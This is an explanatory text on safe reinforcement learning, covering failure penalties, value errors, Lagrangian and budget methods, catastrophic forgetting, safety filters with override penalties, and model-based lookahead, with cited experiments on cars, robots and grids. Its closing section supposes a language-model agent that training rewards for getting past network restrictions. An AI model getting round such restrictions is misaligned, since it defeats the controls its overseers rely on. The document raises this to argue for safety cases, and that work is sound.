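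Suppose a network cannot distinguish between two cars travelling at 20 m/s, one 39 m from the wall and the other 41 m from it. The car at 39 m will crash within four seconds, so each extra point of penalty lowers its value by at least 0.66. The car at 41 m can stop, so its value no longer changes once the penalty is large enough. The network's best single estimate for both cars is the average of their values, so its error for each then grows by at least 0.33 per extra point of penalty.

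### How much error a safe controller can tolerate

Let Q(x, a) be the exact value of action a in state x, and suppose that the network's estimate is never wrong by more than e. Call an action safe if it leads to a viable state. If the network ranks an unsafe action b at least as high as the best safe action a, then

Q(x, b) + e ≥ estimate for b ≥ estimate for a ≥ Q(x, a) − e

The safe action is therefore better by at most 2e. So if the best safe action beats every unsafe one by more than 2e in every viable state, the controller always takes a safe action. It then moves from one viable state to the next and never fails.

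For the car at 50 m and 20 m/s, braking has a value of 40.1 and holding speed has a value of 46.1 − 0.729p, so the gap between them is about 0.729p − 6. The last column of the table below shows an error equal to 1% of the range of values, which runs from −p after a crash to 200 on a long empty road.

| Penalty p | Gap at 50 m | Error that the gap tolerates | 1% of the value range |
|---|---|---|---|
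| 10 | 1.3 | 0.65 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 67 | 33 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 723 | 361 | 12 |

A penalty of 10 is enough if the controller is exactly optimal, but a network with a 1% error could still drive this car into the wall. A penalty of 20 is large enough to tolerate that error. An engineer would have to check the smallest gap over all viable states, which can be smaller than the gap at 50 m.

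The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since an error that shifts both actions equally doesn't change their ranking. It is also hard to confirm, because e is the largest error anywhere, while training reduces an average error over the states in the data. A network could be wrong by 1 in 99% of states and by 50 in the remaining 1% near the edge of the kernel. Its average error would be about 1.5, but the large errors near the edge could still lead to a crash. Many algorithms also train a second network to choose the actions, which can introduce more errors.

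### Why a larger penalty can make training worse

In the table, the 1% error grows more slowly than the gap, so a larger penalty still helps to prevent crashes, but it can worsen performance on the task. At 12.5 m and 5 m/s, holding speed for another second is worth 7.25 and braking at once is worth 2.5. Both actions are safe, and an error below about 2.4 preserves their order. With a penalty of 1,000, the error is 12, so the car may stop too early. Raising the penalty never has this effect at the exact optimum.

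Safety can suffer too if the error grows quickly enough. Let g be the extra return that the unsafe action earns before its penalty, and let w be the discounted weight of that penalty. The gap is then wp − g. If the error is e₀ + kp, the controller is certain to be safe when

p > (g + 2e₀)/(w − 2k)

This has a solution only if k is below w/2. For the car, w is 0.729, so k can be anything below about 0.36. For the satellite at γ = 0.6, w is only about 0.01 for a failure nine steps away. An error of just over 0.5% of the penalty then removes the guarantee, however large the penalty is.

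If the error grows faster than the penalty, the penalty also has an upper limit. For example, if the car's error were 1 + 0.001p², only penalties between about 11 and 353 would satisfy the condition at 50 m. An engineer doesn't know this curve before training, so she has to find the workable range by experiment.

### Experiments with different penalties

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested penalty sizes on a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. The goal gives 1 point, each step costs 0.1, and a random move replaces the agent's choice 25% of the time. They trained the agent with Q-learning, storing a separate value for each pair of state and action, and averaged the results over 70 runs of 10,000 episodes. They varied the reward for entering the lava from −5 to 0. Small penalties produced unsafe controllers, and large penalties slowed learning.

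This test used no neural network, so shared weights cannot explain the delay. Random outcomes probably explain part of it. If the agent has four moves, one of which leads into lava, it slips into the lava about 6% of the time. At the test's learning rate of 0.1, these slips alone make the estimated value fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 5.5% of the penalty. For a penalty of 5, that is 0.28, or almost three steps' worth of reward.

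The algorithm sets the reward for failure to the lowest learned value minus the highest, so the penalty doesn't have to be fixed in advance. On the grid, this worked about as well as a good fixed penalty. But the penalty can keep growing if failure is unavoidable from some state. The value of that state approaches the reward for failure, which lowers the lowest value and so increases the penalty again.

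They also tested the algorithm on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI. In their version of one task, a robot had to reach a series of goals, and hitting an obstacle ended the episode with a reward of −1. They compared four methods over ten training runs each:

- TRPO, a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the controller
- TRPO with their estimated penalty
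- TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier
- CPO, which builds a cost limit into each update.

The version with the estimated penalty had by far the lowest failure rate but somewhat lower returns. The others earned their reward in short, risky runs that often ended in a collision. In a second task with a single large obstacle, randomly replacing actions made little difference to the new method over five runs.

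Plain TRPO already received −1 for a collision, so its comparison with the new method is between a small penalty and a larger one. The result supports choosing the penalty carefully. It is weaker evidence against multipliers and CPO, because the researchers set the permitted cost to zero, and no controller that still explores is guaranteed to meet that limit.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym and supplied the baseline code for these tests. Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that CPO accumulated the least cost in that study, followed by TRPO with a multiplier and then plain TRPO. Belouadah and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that simpler methods can perform as well as CPO or better. Both readings are possible, since a controller can keep its cost low by achieving little.

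*Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (So and Fan, 2023) provides the clearest evidence that a penalty can be too large. So and Fan used PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train controllers to reach a target region and stay there without breaking safety limits. At every step, they added a penalty equal to a coefficient multiplied by the distance beyond the limit. They trained controllers with coefficients of 0, 1 and 10.

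On a simple system with a position and a speed, 100% of runs were safe with the largest penalty, compared with 55% and 61% with the other two. On another simple system every controller was safe, but the largest penalty raised the cost of the task from 0.363 to 0.459. So and Fan attribute the increase to the difference in scale between the large penalties in unsafe regions and the small costs near the goal, which made the values hard to learn accurately. This matches the example of the car that stops too early.

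On harder systems the largest penalty also made the controller unsafe:

| Training method | Hopper: safe runs | Hopper: stays at target | F-16: safe runs | F-16: stays at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 0% | 89% | 0% | 92% |
| PPO, coefficient 1 | 68% | 66% | 66% | 74% |
| PPO, coefficient 10 | 4% | 9% | 0% | 9% |
| CPPO, with a multiplier | 72% | 9% | 83% | 1% |
| EFPPO, their method | 83% | 84% | 82% | 84% |

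Hopper, the one-legged robot, has 12 state variables here and had to stop at a chosen position without falling or leaning too far. The F-16, a simulated fighter jet with 17 state variables, had to settle at low altitude inside a narrow corridor. Some starting states may have been unviable, so even a perfect controller might score below 100%.

So and Fan suspect that the larger costs destabilised training. They did not measure the error in the learned values, so the experiment doesn't confirm the exact mechanism. They also tested only three coefficients, which is too few to locate the best one. But the fall from 68% to 4% shows that multiplying the penalty by ten is not a reliable precaution.

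### Letting the algorithm adjust the penalty

Lagrangian methods are meant to avoid this choice by adjusting a multiplier during training, but the multiplier often changes too late. The controller takes risks while the multiplier is small, and by the time constraint violations have fallen, the multiplier may be so large that the controller becomes overcautious. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such instability as a widely recognised problem, even with a single multiplier.

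For a fixed controller with average cost c and limit d, the multiplier λ is chosen to minimise λ(d − c). This makes λ zero if the cost is below the limit, and the largest permitted value if the cost is above it. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that this abrupt switch occurs even when the algorithm knows c exactly.

One remedy is to add a quadratic penalty, which responds to a violation immediately, while the multiplier is still adjusting. Another is to treat updating the multiplier as a control problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) does this with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. It reports smaller oscillations during training, though only in simulation.

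Belouadah and colleagues compared twelve methods, including their own CSPO, on nine simulated tasks with five training runs each. CSPO scales its quadratic penalty according to how strongly a change in the network's weights affects the cost, so that it makes smaller corrections where it might overshoot. Four of the methods illustrate the range of results:

| Method | Treatment of cost | Tasks with average cost within the limit | Return on PointGoal | Return on Hopper |
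|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSPO | multiplier and scaled quadratic penalty | 9 of 9 | 23.8 | 1,692 |
| PPO-Lag | multiplier | 5 of 9 | 21.8 | 607 |
| EPO | penalty from a separate network | 8 of 9 | 20.2 | 1,340 |
| IPO | penalty that rises steeply near the limit | 1 of 9 | 23.4, over the limit | 186, over the limit |

Of the two penalty methods, EPO mostly stayed within the limit but earned less than CSPO in eight tasks, while IPO nearly always exceeded the limit. CSPO was the most reliable of the four, but on HalfCheetah, a running task, at least four other methods earned more without exceeding the limit. Belouadah and colleagues used different CSPO settings for running and navigation tasks, so some of its advantage may come from tuning.

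These tasks are bounded-risk problems because they permit a cost of up to 25 per episode. A controller that meets this limit may still enter unsafe regions regularly. Belouadah and colleagues warn that CSPO needs accurate estimates of how the cost changes, and that these estimates become noisy when costs are sparse. Costs are extremely sparse when failures almost never happen.

Multipliers have a further problem when no failures are allowed. In So and Fan's version of this problem, staying inside the limits counts as zero violation, however large the margin, so the multiplier rises after every violation and never comes down. If training includes unviable starting states, violations never stop, and the multiplier grows until it reaches a preset maximum or training becomes unstable. CPPO, the multiplier method in their comparison, can damp oscillations, but this doesn't help because the multiplier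 only rises.

### Using a cost budget instead of a penalty

EFPPO, an alternative by So and Fan, replaces the multiplier with a budget z for the task's cost. The controller minimises the larger of the worst violation during the run and the total cost minus z. Using the worst violation makes the method similar to Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

The earlier one-number problem shows how this works. There x can be anything from 0 to 2, more is better, and x must not exceed 1. Let the cost be 2 − x, so the controller minimises the larger of x − 1 and 2 − x − z:

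| Budget z | Best x | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

A positive result means the budget is too small for a safe solution. The smallest budget with a result of zero or less is 1, which gives the exact answer, x = 1. Changing z moves the cost curve up or down without making it steeper, so the network never has to fit values multiplied by a huge coefficient.

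As a system moves, the cost of each step is subtracted from the remaining budget. So and Fan train one controller for many budgets. They then find the smallest workable budget from each of many sampled states and train a second network to predict it. On the F-16, with a fixed budget of 1.8, 86% of runs were safe but only 2% stayed at the target. With predicted budgets, 82% were safe and 84% stayed at the target. They attribute the small drop in safety to errors in the second network's predictions. The reformulation therefore reduces the problem of scale but still depends on accurate learning.

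EFPPO, like the joint method of Rao and colleagues, accounts for the worst moment of a run. Both methods have promising results, but these don't show that such methods always beat a well-chosen penalty.

### Forgetting what failure looks like

A controller that learns to avoid failure stops producing examples of it, so if it trains only on recent experience, failures eventually disappear from its data. Training continues to change the network's weights to fit other states, and nothing corrects the values of dangerous actions if they drift upwards. Once the error exceeds what the gap tolerates, the controller may fail again. A larger penalty doesn't prevent this drift, because the penalty affects training only through examples that contain a failure.

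Shared weights cause this forgetting. A table of separate values doesn't have the problem, because each entry stays the same until the agent tries that action again.

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, found that even on toy problems, agents periodically returned to catastrophic states they had learned to avoid. Their method, *intrinsic fear*, trains a second network to predict the probability of an imminent catastrophe, multiplies this probability by a constant, and subtracts the result from the values that the main network learns. It improved results on several Atari games, and they prove a limit on how much the extra penalty can reduce average return.

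*Trial without Error* (2017) tested whether forgetting or ordinary randomness was the cause. Its agent trained on the video game Pong with an overseer who blocked catastrophic actions, yet still attempted one about once in every 100 episodes. An agent that chooses at random among its actions will occasionally pick a bad one, but in an ordinary agent that had already mastered the game, the probability of the catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3. Such large swings suggest that the network was repeatedly losing what it had learned.

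Both papers are about a decade old, and it is unclear how badly current algorithms forget. The conditions for forgetting still exist. PPO, for example, discards its experience after each update. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran, 2024) keeps unsafe transitions in a separate store, so some designers still take precautions, but that doesn't measure how much algorithms forget. A direct test would keep training a current algorithm long after its last failure and track how likely it is to choose actions known to be unsafe.

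### Setting up the training

To look for the smallest sufficient penalty, an engineer can train at several penalties, such as 10, 30, 100 and 300, with several runs at each. She should test every controller from starting states near the edge of the kernel and record both its return and its failures. If failures decrease as the penalty rises, the smaller penalties were too weak. If failures increase again or the return drops sharply, the penalty is probably too hard to learn.

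Penalising a warning sign before failure, as advised earlier, also helps here because it widens the gap without adding larger numbers to the values. For a satellite nine steps from failure at γ = 0.6, moving the penalty to the next step increases its weight sixtyfold.

Dividing all the rewards and the penalty by the same number keeps the network's outputs in a manageable range and doesn't change which controller is optimal. But the penalty stays just as large relative to the task's rewards. With the car's values divided by 1,000, the choice between braking now and braking a second later depends on a difference of 0.005.

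Honari and colleagues instead multiply positive rewards by a factor that falls as the estimated risk of failure rises. They multiply negative rewards by a factor proportional to that risk, so negative rewards almost disappear when the controller is safe. This removes much of the incentive to escape negative rewards by failing, but it also changes the task. If using fuel earns a negative reward, for example, a safe controller gains little by saving fuel.

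To prevent forgetting, the engineer can reserve a fixed share of each training batch for failures and the steps that led to them. If the algorithm changes the penalty during training, it should recalculate the penalty for each stored failure, or the controller will keep learning from the old value. If outcomes are random, repeating failures too often makes an action look riskier than it is. An action that fails 1% of the time appears to fail about 9% of the time if each failure is ten times as likely to enter a batch as each success. Giving the repeated examples less weight corrects this.

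The engineer should also choose starting states to suit the algorithm. Unviable starts help a network learn where the kernel ends, but they can drive a multiplier upwards without limit. Because the probability of a dangerous action can swing during training, she should test the exact network she plans to use, even if a version saved an hour earlier passed.

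## Keeping the system safe during training

A failure penalty can make the optimal controller safe, but it has no effect on training until the learner has received it. Suppose a learner controls the braking car without knowing the dynamics and treats every state separately. At 30 m from the wall and 20 m/s, the car can no longer stop in time. To learn this from experience, the learner has to try both holding speed, which takes the car to 10 m at 20 m/s, and braking, which takes it to 12.5 m at 15 m/s. It then has to try both actions from each of those states, and all four attempts end in the wall. The learner therefore crashes four times to establish that a single combination of distance and speed is unsafe.

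The learner crashes four times whether the penalty is 20 or 20,000. Before the first crash, its data would be the same if the wall were a bank of fog, so the data give it no reason to stop. A learner that always stops would avoid crashing, but it would also never drive through fog.

In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) reach the same conclusion for robots that can get stuck, such as an arm that pushes an object off its table. They penalise states from which the robot cannot recover, but expect it to enter some of them while it explores, so they try to reduce the human work this causes. The robot learns to recognise when it is stuck and asks for a reset. A person then labels which of its recent states were irrecoverable. Every state after an irrecoverable one is also irrecoverable, so a binary search over 10,000 steps can find the first one with about 14 questions.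 On difficult manipulation tasks, the method needed only about 100 interventions in 3 million steps. It is unsuitable when the first failure would destroy the robot.

### What the engineer has to know beforehand

To prevent even the first failure, the engineer has to supply information that the learner cannot safely collect. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, call safe exploration hopeless unless the system starts somewhere safe. They add that a safe start is not enough if safety can change abruptly between neighbouring states, because a visit to one state then reveals nothing about the next. Four kinds of prior knowledge are common:

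| Prior knowledge | Example for the car | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| A safe starting set | standing still, far from the wall | a place to collect the first data |
| A backup controller | full braking | a way to stay safe wherever it is known to work |
| Smoothness | similar speeds need similar stopping distances | evidence about states the car has not visited |
| A model with an error bound | the brakes deliver at least 3 m/s² | warning of a failure before it happens |

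The main methods use different parts of this knowledge. They also differ in whether the learner can still reach the best safe controller:

| Method | Failures during training | Final controller |
|---|---|---|
| Expand a known safe region | none, with high probability, if the assumptions hold | the best within the region the learner could certify |
| Constrain each update | usually fewer, but not zero | aims at the best controller within a risk limit |
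| Filter unsafe actions | none if the filter is correct | the best that the filter permits, and it may depend on the filter |
| Filter, with a penalty for each override | as with a filter | the best that the filter permits, without needing it afterwards |
| Look ahead with a learned model | fewer, but not zero | the penalised optimum, if the model is accurate |

### How much of the boundary the learner has to find

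Finding the whole boundary between safe and unsafe actions would take a lot of data, and many of the samples near it could end in failure. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) shows that a learner often needs only part of this boundary. The method starts with a *nominal controller*, which does the task but may be unsafe, and an estimate of which actions are safe in each state. If the estimate excludes the nominal action, the system takes the closest permitted action instead.

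For example, suppose the car can brake at any rate from 0 to 5 m/s² and its nominal controller never brakes. At 47.4 m and 20 m/s, it has to brake at a rate of at least about 3 m/s² for the next second to remain able to stop. The estimate must permit 3 and exclude everything below it. Whether it permits 4 doesn't matter, because the car will brake at 3 either way.

The excluded range is an example of the *critical set*, which contains the unsafe actions in viable states that are at least as close to the nominal action as the closest safe action is. Massiani and colleagues prove that an estimate that permits the closest safe actions gives the right correction in every viable state if and only if it excludes the whole critical set. Such an estimate can leave out many other safe actions, and it can even permit unsafe actions that are further from the nominal action than the closest safe one.

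The learner can therefore explore by following the nominal controller and correcting it with the current estimate. If the estimate wrongly permits a critical action, the system eventually takes it, and the result, which may be a failure, corrects the estimate. In a test on a simple simulated hovering craft, the learner collected 196 samples over 20 episodes and failed four times, the last time in episode 15. By the end, its corrected actions differed from the best ones by no more than 2% of the action range on average, although the estimated safe set was 43% smaller than the true one. When the nominal controller chose actions at random, every unsafe action was critical, and the learner had to find almost the whole boundary of the safe set.

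The test used a learning method from *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019). They likewise guarantee safety only once learning is complete, but they find that the unfinished estimate already prevents many failures. If a learner also improves its nominal controller, the critical set changes with the controller, so actions that used to be irrelevant can become dangerous. Massiani and colleagues leave open how much extra data this requires.

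### Expanding a known safe region

A learner can start in a region known to be safe and enlarge it step by step. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, compare this to a novice helicopter pilot who at first flies low enough to land safely if the engine is switched off. Their learner goes only where it can return to its starting point with at least a chosen probability.

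That probability has to account for what the learner doesn't know. Suppose a robot has two equally likely maps. On one, the upper path leads home and the lower path is a trap, and on the other, the paths are reversed. Both maps have a way home, but the robot doesn't know which map is right, so its chance of returning is only 50%. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a safe exploration plan exists is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. They instead solve a stricter version of the problem, which keeps the guarantee but rules out some safe exploration.

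Turchetta and colleagues use smoothness to certify states as safe before the learner visits them. Suppose a rover must avoid slopes steeper than a limit, and the slope changes by at most 2° per metre. If the slope where it stands is at least 6° below the limit, every point within 3 m is safe. The rover then considers the safe points where a measurement could enlarge the known safe region, drives to the one it is most uncertain about, and repeats the process. It enters a new state only if it can also get back to the region it already knows. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the rover never breaks the limit and eventually explores everything that any method could certify in this way, up to a chosen measurement accuracy. The proof assumes that the rover knows exactly where each move leads and that only the safety of the terrain is unknown.

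The final controller can still be worse than the best safe one, for reasons that more data will not remove:

- **Narrow margins.** Suppose the rover moves in steps of 1 m and the only path to a valuable site is always 1° below the limit. The path is safe, but to certify the next step the rover needs a margin of at least 2° where it stands. It never takes the path.
- **One-way trips.** A valley may be safe and rewarding but impossible to leave. A controller that goes there and stays never fails, so it counts as safe in the constrained problem. A learner that must always be able to return cannot try it.

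### Constraining each update

Other methods let the learner explore freely but limit the expected cost of each new controller. CPO is the best-known example. They need little prior knowledge, but they estimate costs from data, and early in training there is little data on failures.

*Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (2024) compares CPO with a simple learner whose actions a correction controller can override. CPO converged after 100 to 150 episodes, but it was not entirely safe during training, and its final controller took about 80 steps to do the task. Without corrections, the simple learner was often unsafe and needed about 400 episodes to reach 47 to 50 steps. With corrections, it learned at a similar rate and never broke the safety limit.

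Methods that adjust a multiplier give even weaker assurance of safety during training. *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (2021) describes PPO with a multiplier as safe only asymptotically and finds that it often violates the constraints during training. The paper's own method keeps most, but not all, intermediate controllers within the limit.

Lowering the cost limit does not reliably make training safer. In tests on simulated robots, *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) finds that PPO with a multiplier did worse on both reward and safety with a limit of 2 than with a limit of 25. Giving the learner more information about safety helps more consistently. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) adds a learned model of safety to CPO and a similar algorithm. On three simulated walking robots, this improved safety or learning speed even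 though the model started with no prior information. The robots still failed during training, as expected when a learner has to discover what counts as failure.

### Safety filters and the price of caution

A safety filter can prevent failures from the first run, whatever the learner proposes. In the car example, the filter lets the car hold its speed only if full braking could still stop it in time afterwards. Otherwise, the filter applies the brakes. The learner can be untrained because safety depends only on the filter and the brakes.

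The engineer has to set the braking rate that the filter uses, and overestimating it is dangerous. If the filter is set to 5 m/s² but the brakes deliver only 3 m/s², it allows the car to travel at 20 m/s just over 40 m from the wall. The car then needs about 67 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 12.6 m/s.

A cautious choice prevents this but slows the car down. At a distance d, a filter that assumes a braking rate b permits a speed of up to √(2bd). If the brakes really deliver 5 m/s², the limits at 40 m are:

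| Assumed braking rate | Highest speed permitted at 40 m | Share of the true limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 15.5 m/s | 77% |
| 4 m/s² | 17.9 m/s | 89% |
| 4.8 m/s² | 19.6 m/s | 98% |
| 5 m/s² | 20 m/s | 100% |

The shares are the same at every distance. A better learning algorithm cannot recover the lost speed while the filter stays the same, because the filter overrides any controller that drives faster.

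Learning reduces the speed loss when the car can safely measure what the filter would otherwise have to assume. The car can test its brakes far from the wall, where weak brakes do no harm. Once the tests establish that the brakes deliver at least 4.8 m/s², the engineer can update the filter, which reduces the speed loss to 2%.

The loss remains if the measurements needed to remove it lie outside the region the filter permits. Suppose the track is only 40 m long and the brakes might be weaker at high speed. The car can then test them only up to 15.5 m/s. If the engineer knows how quickly braking can weaken as speed rises, the car can raise this limit gradually by testing slightly higher speeds each time. If the engineer doesn't know this, the limit stays at 15.5 m/s even if the brakes are perfect.

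In other cases there is no loss to remove. If the brakes deliver 5 m/s² on dry days and 3 m/s² on wet ones, and the car cannot tell whether the day is wet or dry, 15.5 m/s is the correct limit. More driving would not change that limit, but a rain sensor would let the car go faster on dry days.

### A penalty for being overridden

A filter also keeps the learner from experiencing failures. The car may learn to drive at the wall at full speed because the filter always brakes in time, and then crash when the engineer removes the filter. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) solves this by penalising the learner whenever the filter overrides it.

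Their filter compares the proposed action with the backup controller. Let R(x, a) be an estimate of the discounted risk of taking action a and then following the backup. The filter overrides the action if

R(x, a) − R(x, backup action) > η

for a small threshold η. At 50 m and 20 m/s, with γ = 0.9, braking has a risk of 0 and holding speed has a risk of 0.729, so the filter overrides any attempt to hold. At 70 m both risks are 0, so it does nothing. At 30 m both are 0.81, and again it does nothing, because braking would not prevent the crash. A filter that blocked every action above a fixed risk would block both actions there.

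When the filter intervenes, the backup controller takes the real system to safety, but for the learner the run ends at that moment with a reward of −1. An ordinary unconstrained reinforcement-learning algorithm then maximises this modified reward.

Wagener and colleagues prove that no optimal controller of the modified problem ever triggers the filter. If a controller triggers it in some state, its return from that state is −1. Every state has at least one action that the filter permits, so a second controller could choose only permitted actions from that state onwards. Rewards in their setting are never negative, so the second controller's return is at least 0, and the first controller is not optimal.

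Any override penalty above zero is enough for this result. For the car at 50 m, a failure penalty has to exceed about 8.2 because it must outweigh the reward for driving on until the crash. The override penalty applies immediately and ends the run, so the car gains nothing by triggering the filter. With negative rewards, the size of the override penalty would matter, because a controller might trigger the filter just to end the run.

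Size also matters for controllers that are only nearly optimal. Let K be the override penalty, ε the amount by which training falls short of the optimum, and P the discounted probability that the filter would override the controller used for comparison, such as the best safe one. Wagener and colleagues prove two bounds for the trained controller without its filter:

loss of return ≤ (K + 1/(1 − γ))P + ε

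added risk ≤ ε/K

The added risk is relative to the same controller with the filter on. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100. If P is 1% and ε is 0.5, the bounds are:

| Override penalty K | Largest loss of return | Largest added risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.005 |

With a penalty of K = 1, a controller within half a point of the optimum could still be very unsafe. Raising K to 100 reduces the permitted risk a hundredfold and adds only one point to the possible loss. But the table uses a fixed ε of 0.5, and a large penalty can make the values harder to learn.

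The first bound also accounts for return lost because the filter is cautious. If the best controller would almost certainly trigger the filter, P is close to 1 and the bound exceeds the highest possible return, so it guarantees nothing. Wagener and colleagues suggest using the data collected during training to refine the filter, which can reduce P.

Wagener and colleagues tested the method on a simulated point robot and a simulated running robot called half-cheetah. On half-cheetah, it caused orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than CPO and two multiplier methods, and its returns after training were comparable to those of CPO. One version used a simple filter that checked only the robot's predicted height after the next action. It had no violations during training, but its controller was consistently unsafe without the filter. Wagener and colleagues think this filter probably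 overrode every action in some states. In that case the proof fails, because a controller can earn enough reward on the way to such a state to outweigh the penalty. Filters that planned several steps ahead produced controllers that stayed safe without them. Because a lack of violations during training with a filter isn't evidence that the controller is safe alone, engineers have to test it again with the filter off.

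### Looking ahead with a learned model

If the learner has a model of the dynamics, it can receive the failure penalty in simulation before the real system fails. Thomas and colleagues do this in an algorithm called SMBPO. The engineer only has to specify which states count as failures. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Run the current controller on the real system and store the data.
2. Train several neural networks to predict the next state.
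3. Simulate ten steps ahead from stored states, and apply the failure penalty wherever the simulation reaches a failure.
4. Update the controller, mostly with simulated data.

A safety guarantee can be proved for an idealised model-based learner. Suppose the model predicts a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and the learner values each action by the worst state in the set. If some action's worst-case value is at least r_min/(1 − γ), the lowest return that a safe controller can have, then the action with the highest worst-case value is safe.

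Like a cautious filter, this guarantee excludes some states that are actually safe. If the model allows for braking rates from 3 to 5 m/s², a car travelling at 18 m/s with 40 m of room could need 54 m to stop in the worst case. No action then has a high enough worst-case value, even though the real car needs only 32 m. As data narrows the range of braking rates, the guarantee covers more states.

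The guarantee does not hold for the practical algorithm. The algorithm averages the networks' predictions instead of taking the worst case, because Thomas and colleagues found that averaging worked better and suspected that the worst case harmed exploration. It also collects its first data with a random controller, which can fail before the model has learned anything.

Their experiments used four simulated robots, three of which failed by falling over and one by touching the ground with its head. The standard tasks reward the first three for staying upright, but the researchers removed this reward so that the task reward would not also encode safety. SMBPO's returns were similar to or better than those of four model-free safe-learning methods, with a fraction of their violations. Without the failure penalty, the same model-based algorithm learned about as quickly but failed more often.

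Larger penalties substantially reduced violations but slowed learning. The size of the penalty made no difference to the number of crashes for the table-based learner at the start, but it matters here because the model and the networks extend the penalty to states the robot has not yet visited.

Later comparisons support these results. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (2022) tested SMBPO on four robot tasks against two constrained methods, which had much lower returns despite many violations. *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate* (2022) also finds fewer violations with model-based methods, and attributes this to the fact that they need less real data. Part of SMBPO's advantage may therefore come from shorter training rather than foresight, though this still helps an engineer who wants to limit total crashes.

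### How close current methods come to zero failures

Training without failures is possible in small simulated systems. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (Luo and Ma, 2021) starts with a controller that is safe but earns almost no reward. Its algorithm learns a model, a better controller and a barrier function that certifies where the controller is safe. The algorithm had no violations on tasks with two to four state variables, while earlier methods had hundreds before reaching decent rewards. The safety argument assumes that the model's error estimates are correct. Even these small tasks were difficult, especially when the best controller had to operate near the edge of the safe region.

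On larger tasks, caution can prevent learning altogether. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* reports that SafeDreamer, a model-based algorithm designed to allow almost no violations, came close to that aim but gave up a lot of reward. It failed to learn on two navigation tasks with legged robots, although methods without a model did learn them.

### Language-model agents

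Most of the prior knowledge that these methods need is not available for language-model agents, which act by using software tools. Developers cannot list every harmful action in advance, and stopping a run does not undo what an agent has done to someone else's system. Before a training run, developers can prepare a *safety case*, a documented, evidence-based argument that the run will be acceptably safe. Network restrictions are the closest equivalent to a safety filter, so developers would have to show in the safety case that these restrictions hold against an agent that training may reward for getting past them.
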